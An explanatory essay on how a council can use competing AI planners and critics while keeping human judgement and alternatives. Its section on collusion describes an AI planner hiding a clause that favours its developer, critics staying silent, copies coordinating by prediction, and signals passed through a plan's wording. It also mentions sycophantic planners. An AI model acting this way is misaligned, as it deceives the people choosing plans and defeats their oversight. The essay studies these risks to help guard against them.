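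Consulting several advisers isn't enough if they ignore one another. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's utilities add up exactly to the judge's, but each lawyer thinks he is her only adviser. Suppose 200 of 300 defendants are guilty. The judge would convict them all without further information, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defence lawyer describes all 100 innocent defendants and 100 of the guilty ones in identical terms, which makes the judge just willing to acquit them. She decides 200 cases correctly, the same as if she had convicted everyone. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would gain by revealing who was guilty. A council may likewise get little from four planners that their developers designed without rivals in mind.

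The model also assumes that the user knows every available action and can take any of them, so the advisers influence her only through information. A council that has never heard of an orbital bus network is worse off, because it doesn't know all its options. The theorems are therefore more reassuring about advisers' persuasion than about their failure to mention a plan. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised, and acknowledge that equilibria of such games are hard to compute and that real users may not draw the right conclusions from what they hear.

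### Whether the biases cancel out

The hull condition is plausible when advisers' commercial interests conflict. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several medical models, each biased towards its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company sponsors a model, these biases offset each other and the average of the models matches the doctor's aims. But every sponsor in this example sells drugs. If all the models are also biased towards drugs over physiotherapy, averaging them won't remove that bias.

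The earlier studies of AI-written code show both kinds of bias. Google's model favoured Google's cloud services and Alibaba's favoured Alibaba's. With enough rivals, biases like these should largely cancel out. But the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had the same most common choice in seven of 12 categories. If planners from rival companies all measure success in minutes saved, a council that consults five of them is in the same position as the chooser facing proposers at 85 and 90.

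The condition could also hold because developers all aim at the user's utility but err in different directions. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many advisers would then be enough. With four plans and ten possible states of the world, 369 advisers would give a 95 per cent chance that their unweighted average is within 0.1 of the user's utility for every plan in every state. Fewer may be enough if the weights are better chosen. The formula assumes that the advisers' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models trained on much of the same text. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, averaging 369 advisers would reduce the error only about as much as averaging three or four independent ones.

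Collina and colleagues also tested how well weighted averages of models match people. In one experiment, they gave a single OpenAI model 100 rewordings of an instruction to rate films like an average viewer. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had about 71 per cent less squared error against real viewers' ratings than the best single version. But the unweighted average did worse than the best single version, which suggests that the versions shared a bias, as would be unsurprising given that they were all the same model.

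A test with survey data is more relevant because it used nine different language models and individual Americans' answers to opinion polls. Weighted combinations again matched people better than the best single model. But these experiments measure average error, and ε depends on the largest error. So a combination that fits a council's priorities on most questions could still be badly wrong about late buses from the hospital.

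The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six advisers and calculated the outcome of competition among them. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and usually better. Adding a second adviser brought a significant gain in most cases, which is encouraging for a council that can afford only one more planner. But the simulated advisers consistently pursued fixed utilities. The evidence that today's models have stable goals is weak, so the theory may fit the companies behind the models better than the models themselves.

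Adding AI proposers may also leave gaps that people would have filled. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in both the literature they cited and the ideas they put forward. The comparison measures coverage, which is what a council wants from extra proposers, better than it measures quality, because a proposal that nobody went on to publish may still have been good.

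### Whether the systems would collude

Competition among AI systems doesn't protect the person choosing a plan if the systems collude. In section 20 of his 2019 report, which he adapts in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligent system. He argues that collusion is fragile among many systems that differ in knowledge and role and can't easily communicate, even if none of them is weak.

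For example, a planner might hide in its 600-page plan a clause that only its developer's ticket machines can satisfy. Ten critics check the plan separately, and each earns a reward for exposing a genuine fault. The planner needs all ten to stay silent, but it can't bargain with critics it can't contact, or return the favour later if they keep no memory of the case. If each critic independently has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the clause, it stays hidden 11 per cent of the time. If the critics are copies that always reach the same conclusion, it stays hidden 80 per cent of the time.

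Very capable systems might not need to communicate to collude. A copy could infer that the other copies will reason as it does, and so will stay silent if it does. Systems that aren't copies might predict each other well enough to do the same, or pass signals through the wording of a plan. These examples don't refute Drexler's claim, which requires only that some arrangements prevent collusion. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks collusion is inevitable, but a council is protected only if the arrangement it uses is one of those. The most convenient arrangement, a single company's model in every role, is probably among the worst.

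The reward also works only if somebody can tell a real fault from an invented one. If the council rewards every objection, critics will object to everything. Checking an objection is often much easier than finding it, since the critic can point to the page with the clause about ticket machines. Checking is harder when the objection rests on a forecast that only another AI system can evaluate.

For current systems, shared blind spots seem a bigger problem than conspiracy. Ten critics all trained on road-engineering reports could overlook the hospital's night shift without hiding anything. Rewarding critics for exposing faults won't help if none of them recognises the fault.

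### How well AI critics judge plans

In Drexler's open agency, critics help people compare plans. They can have as much influence as the planners, because a critic that cuts 300 plans to four decides which options are left to choose from. The council therefore needs to know how good a critic's judgement is and what kinds of plans it tends to favour.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's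 Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Its score rose to 69 per cent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it. A council's plans all answer the same brief, so a critic with this tendency would favour the plan that follows the brief most literally, even if the brief left out something important.

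More critics would help if their errors were independent. The majority vote of 13 such critics, each with a 60 per cent chance of matching the experts, would match them 77 per cent of the time. Thirteen copies of one critic that always gave the same answer would still match them only 60 per cent of the time.

The test may underestimate both people and models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. The labels are also expert opinions, which can be wrong. The estimated agreement among researchers was only 53 per cent before discussion, and some disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal. A critic that pointed out such misreadings could therefore help people choose even if its own verdicts were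 unreliable.

AI systems do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments for eight AI research problems, while a separate agent ran each experiment and reported the result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the expert baseline, which was the best human attempt at each task. It reached the same score with less than half as much computing for its experiments, although the plausible range runs from a slight advantage to a more than fourfold one. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging a finished proposal, and the problems came with a score that showed whether an idea had worked.

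A council could make its critics' work more like this by asking them to run tests instead of giving verdicts. Each critic could simulate all four plans and report how many hospital staff who finish at 22:30 would get home within an hour. The council would choose the test, so its aims would shape the comparison, and staff could check a few journeys by hand. A critic could also suggest tests that the council hadn't thought of. The council would still decide how to weigh the night shift against rush-hour traffic.

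A critic's bias can also affect whose plans get a fair hearing. Suppose the council's own staff submit a plan, which may well be better than the AI systems' plans. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. But if the critic favours plans written by AI systems, the staff's plan could lose to a worse one before any councillor reads it. The council could remove the authors' names and have people rewrite every plan in the same style, but a model may still recognise the kind of solution it would have chosen. It would be safer to let the critic comment on the staff's plan but not remove it from the menu.

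## Alternatives written by people

A council can benefit from having staff who could write their own plan, even if they never write it. In Romer and Rosenthal's budget model, the chooser wants 50, the status quo is 20, and a proposer whose ideal is 90 gets 80 accepted. Suppose the chooser's staff could write a plan at 50, and the effort of writing it would be as bad for the chooser as a budget 5 away from its ideal. The chooser would then refuse anything above 55, so the proposer would offer 55 and the chooser would accept.

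This protection weakens if the staff's plan is worse or more burdensome. If the best they can do is 35, their plan is 15 away from the ideal of 50 and its burden is equivalent to another 5, so the chooser will accept anything up to 70.

| Staff's best plan | Cost of writing it | Highest offer the chooser accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 |
| 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 35 | 5 | 70 |
| 35 | 15 | 80 |

In the last row, turning to the staff is no better than keeping the status quo, so having them makes no difference. When the staff can match the chooser's ideal, the offer also follows that ideal more closely. If the ideal drops from 50 to 40, the offer drops from 55 to 45. Without the staff, it would drop from 80 to 60.

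The proposer makes the lower offer only if it expects the staff to do the work. But if it offers 80 anyway, the chooser can get the staff's plan at 50 for a cost of 5, which is as good for the chooser as accepting an offer of 55.

A plan written by staff can also reveal options the model left out. If the staff plan includes a midnight bus from the hospital, councillors have a reason to ask why none of the model's four plans does.

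### Aims first, then options

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who worked on the earlier research into overlooked objectives, recommends that people identify what they value before looking at options, then use those values to create options. He calls this value-focused thinking. People more commonly start with the available options and ask which is best.

A council could list its objectives before it sees any plan, for example that hospital staff who finish at 22:30 should get home within an hour. Its own planners could then design for these objectives, and councillors could judge every plan by a standard that the AI planner didn't supply. The council should be able to add to the list later, because people forget objectives and sometimes discover them by comparing plans.

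The council can also ask for plans that serve different aims. It might request the plan that most helps people without cars, the one that saves commuters the most time, and the one that is easiest to cancel. The plans would then differ according to the council's aims, but no plan would be designed to serve an aim that nobody named.

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes people planning their use of AI in a similar way. For a week, 16 employees of a large software company wrote with AI "partners" that offered help unprompted. The writers stated a goal for each session, gave each partner a role, such as finding evidence or arguing the other side, and specified when it should step in. Some pictured the finished piece and asked what expertise it needed, while others started from their usual weaknesses. Because the writers had set goals,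 the partners' suggestions could show when a text was drifting from its goal, which one writer valued.

### Answering before the AI does

People can also draft their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people listed arguments for a claim, some using a language model from the start and others working alone first. The ideas of those who started with the model overlapped more with the model's (0.90 against 0.65 on the researchers' measure). These people also felt less autonomy (3.4 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and less ownership of the result (4.0 against 5.0). Some of the difference in overlap was inevitable, because people who write first already have ideas on the page. A council needs those ideas because they give it some options that didn't come from the planner.

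Reading order matters too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries had more influence on people's attitudes and intentions to buy when read before other users' reviews than when read after them. The reviews had about the same influence either way. A council might therefore read residents' comments before the planner's summary of them.

People who form their own answer first may still change it after seeing an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment gave the AI's advice about half the weight in their final one. An expert who had said 40 and then saw the AI's 60 would typically end up near 50. The experts gave the advice more weight under time pressure. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people picked a diagnosis before hearing an AI's recommendation and kept their pick in 76.5 per cent of trials, but that figure includes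 trials in which the AI agreed with them. The odds of switching were about 230 times as high when it disagreed.

Moving towards the AI's answer can be sensible. If an expert and an AI system are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the midpoint between their answers is a better estimate than either one. This doesn't apply to a councillor's ranking of access above speed, because that ranking isn't an estimate.

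One experiment did involve a choice that depended on what people care about. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. Everyone who received advice had first stated a preference, which may have made them less likely to change their minds, but the experiment could not test this.

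Drafting first could backfire if the planner sees the draft, because a sycophantic planner might just agree with it. In *What's the Difference?*, people made their final choice in 2.7 seconds when the AI agreed with them and 6.0 seconds when it didn't, and agreement made them more confident. The council could tell the planner that a staff plan exists but keep its contents private until the planner has submitted its own.

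### Making people think before they accept

Answering first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they can accept a system's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

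When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48 per cent of the time under the three forcing designs combined. Making people answer first worked no better than making them wait or click. On the same questions, people picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time with no AI, 27 per cent with the forcing designs and 8 per cent with immediate suggestions. So people who answered first probably often started with the right ingredient and then gave it up. Across all the questions, though, people did better with the AI than without it, and the forcing designs kept that benefit.

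Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy hard thinking. The paper also notes that nobody seems to have tested forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations. A council that talks to its planner would need that defence.

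Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied the idea to AI-written plans. They gave 214 people writing tasks, each with an AI plan and draft, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was clear only in comparison with the what-if group, not with the group that answered no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no questions. These results support the method only weakly. The questions also kept people's attention on the AI's plan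 and gave even diligent participants no reason to think of a different one.

### Questions instead of finished answers

An AI system can help people develop their own alternatives by asking questions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) asked 486 people for new uses of car parts such as cameras and sensors. In one group, people wrote an idea of up to ten words and GPT-4.1 rewrote it once. In another, the model offered analogies and asked questions while people developed the idea themselves.

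| | No AI | AI rewrites the idea | AI asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, rated by experts | 2.68 | 3.11 | 2.96 |
| Variety of ideas within the group | 0.343 | 0.309 | 0.379 |
| Sense of ownership (out of 7) | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Both kinds of help improved quality, but rewriting made people's ideas more alike than their first versions, while questions made them more varied. In a sample of 20 conversations from the rewriting group, 90 per cent of people simply accepted the AI's version. Writing first did little to preserve those people's own ideas, because the AI did nearly all the work afterwards. A second experiment, with 640 people and a different task, also found more variety with questions than with a single rewrite. An AI that led people through several rounds of suggestions produced about as much variety as questions did.

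The partners in Zhang and colleagues' study also phrased their suggestions as questions, and writers said this left them in control. The writers ignored 58 per cent of the 1,100 suggestions without opening them. Everyone used the same system, so the study can't show whether the questions actually gave writers more influence over the result. Questions failed when writers lacked the knowledge to answer them. One writer said she couldn't work out what she had missed if she had never heard of it. A planner that asks "Have you considered other routes?" won't help a councillor who doesn't know that orbital bus networks exist.

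### Editing a plan together

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research tool in which an AI agent writes a plan as a list of steps, which the user can edit directly or criticise in a message. The agent starts work only after the user accepts the plan, and the user can interrupt it at any time. When 12 people tried the tool, many edited the plans to add their own preferences. This is a more promising use of editing than looking for errors, as people did in the earlier experiment, where their edits slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. But three of the 12 were disappointed that the agent hadn't incorporated their changes.

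Mozannar and colleagues also had a second AI model play the user on 162 test questions. When this simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question, the share answered correctly rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent. The agent asked the simulated user for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, although the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent. The gain suggests that even occasional advice can help a lot if the adviser knows something the planner doesn't. A council's staff may have such knowledge of the city, but a councillor who has read only the summary probably doesn't.

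*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 13 people repairing faulty AI plans shown as diagrams of linked steps. Ten of them preferred to review a plan before running it. Of their 178 messages to the planner, 169 told it what to change and only nine described a problem for it to solve, so they were directing the work closely. But as the sessions went on and they tired, they trusted the AI's help more and checked less, sometimes accepting results because they looked plausible.

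He and colleagues also compared ways of revising a plan automatically. On arithmetic problems, rewriting the whole plan led to the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for rewriting only the selected part. For most kinds of change, the partly rewritten plan was also further from the correct structure. A council that asks for a later hospital bus faces a similar trade-off. Changing only that bus may make the drivers' shifts unworkable, but if the planner rewrites the whole timetable, staff have to recheck everything they had settled.

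### When the AI has better ideas

Human alternatives may soon be much worse than the AI's. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked 28 experienced researchers for ways to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults, with up to eight hours to work on each idea. Teams of AI agents took an average of 6.4 hours to find a method that beat the best human idea for each fault. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

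The agents had an advantage in the comparison because they could test a method, see its score and try again, while the researchers submitted their ideas without testing them. The agents' result for each fault was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck raised it somewhat. But a council would face a similar imbalance, because an AI planner can simulate hundreds of networks in the time the council's staff take to draw one.

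People had chosen the faults and the tests, so the agents were competing on how to reach a fixed end. Staff are more likely to keep an advantage where the end is disputed, or where they have unwritten knowledge of the city. The agents also tended to settle on one approach. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A human alternative might add variety, though Chen and colleagues found no sign that agents did better when they explored more widely.

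In the budget model, a gap in quality works like a higher cost. Suppose the staff can write a plan at 50 for a cost of 5, but the chooser counts its clumsiness relative to the AI's plan as a further cost of 20. The chooser will then accept an AI plan at up to 75. The AI's greater skill leaves the chooser no better off than with the staff's plan, because the proposer can use the whole advantage to move the budget towards 90. If the gap grows to 25, the staff's plan no longer lowers the limit.

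### Keeping the alternative independent

Using AI may also make the staff's own plan worse. *Partnering with Generative AI* cites earlier work in which people performed worse on their own after working with an AI system than they had before. This is weak evidence about professional planners over many years, but even a modest decline would matter. If the staff's best plan fell from 50 to 35, the limit would rise from 55 to 70. The council could have its staff design some smaller projects without AI each year, to keep their skills and to find out how good their plans still are.

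Staff might also draft their alternative with the same AI that wrote the menu. This lowers the plan's cost but may pull it towards the planner's leaning. With AI help, they might produce a plan at 70 that costs 1. The chooser would then accept offers up to 71, so this plan protects it slightly less than an unaided plan at 35 that costs 5. A staff plan at 80 would offer no protection even at zero cost, although the council would appear to have a human alternative.

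Staff can avoid this and still use AI. They could choose the routes, the hours and the people the network should serve, and only then use a different company's model to estimate passengers and costs. Councillors can't tell from a finished plan whether the staff worked in that order, so they would need to see the dated draft from before the AI was involved.
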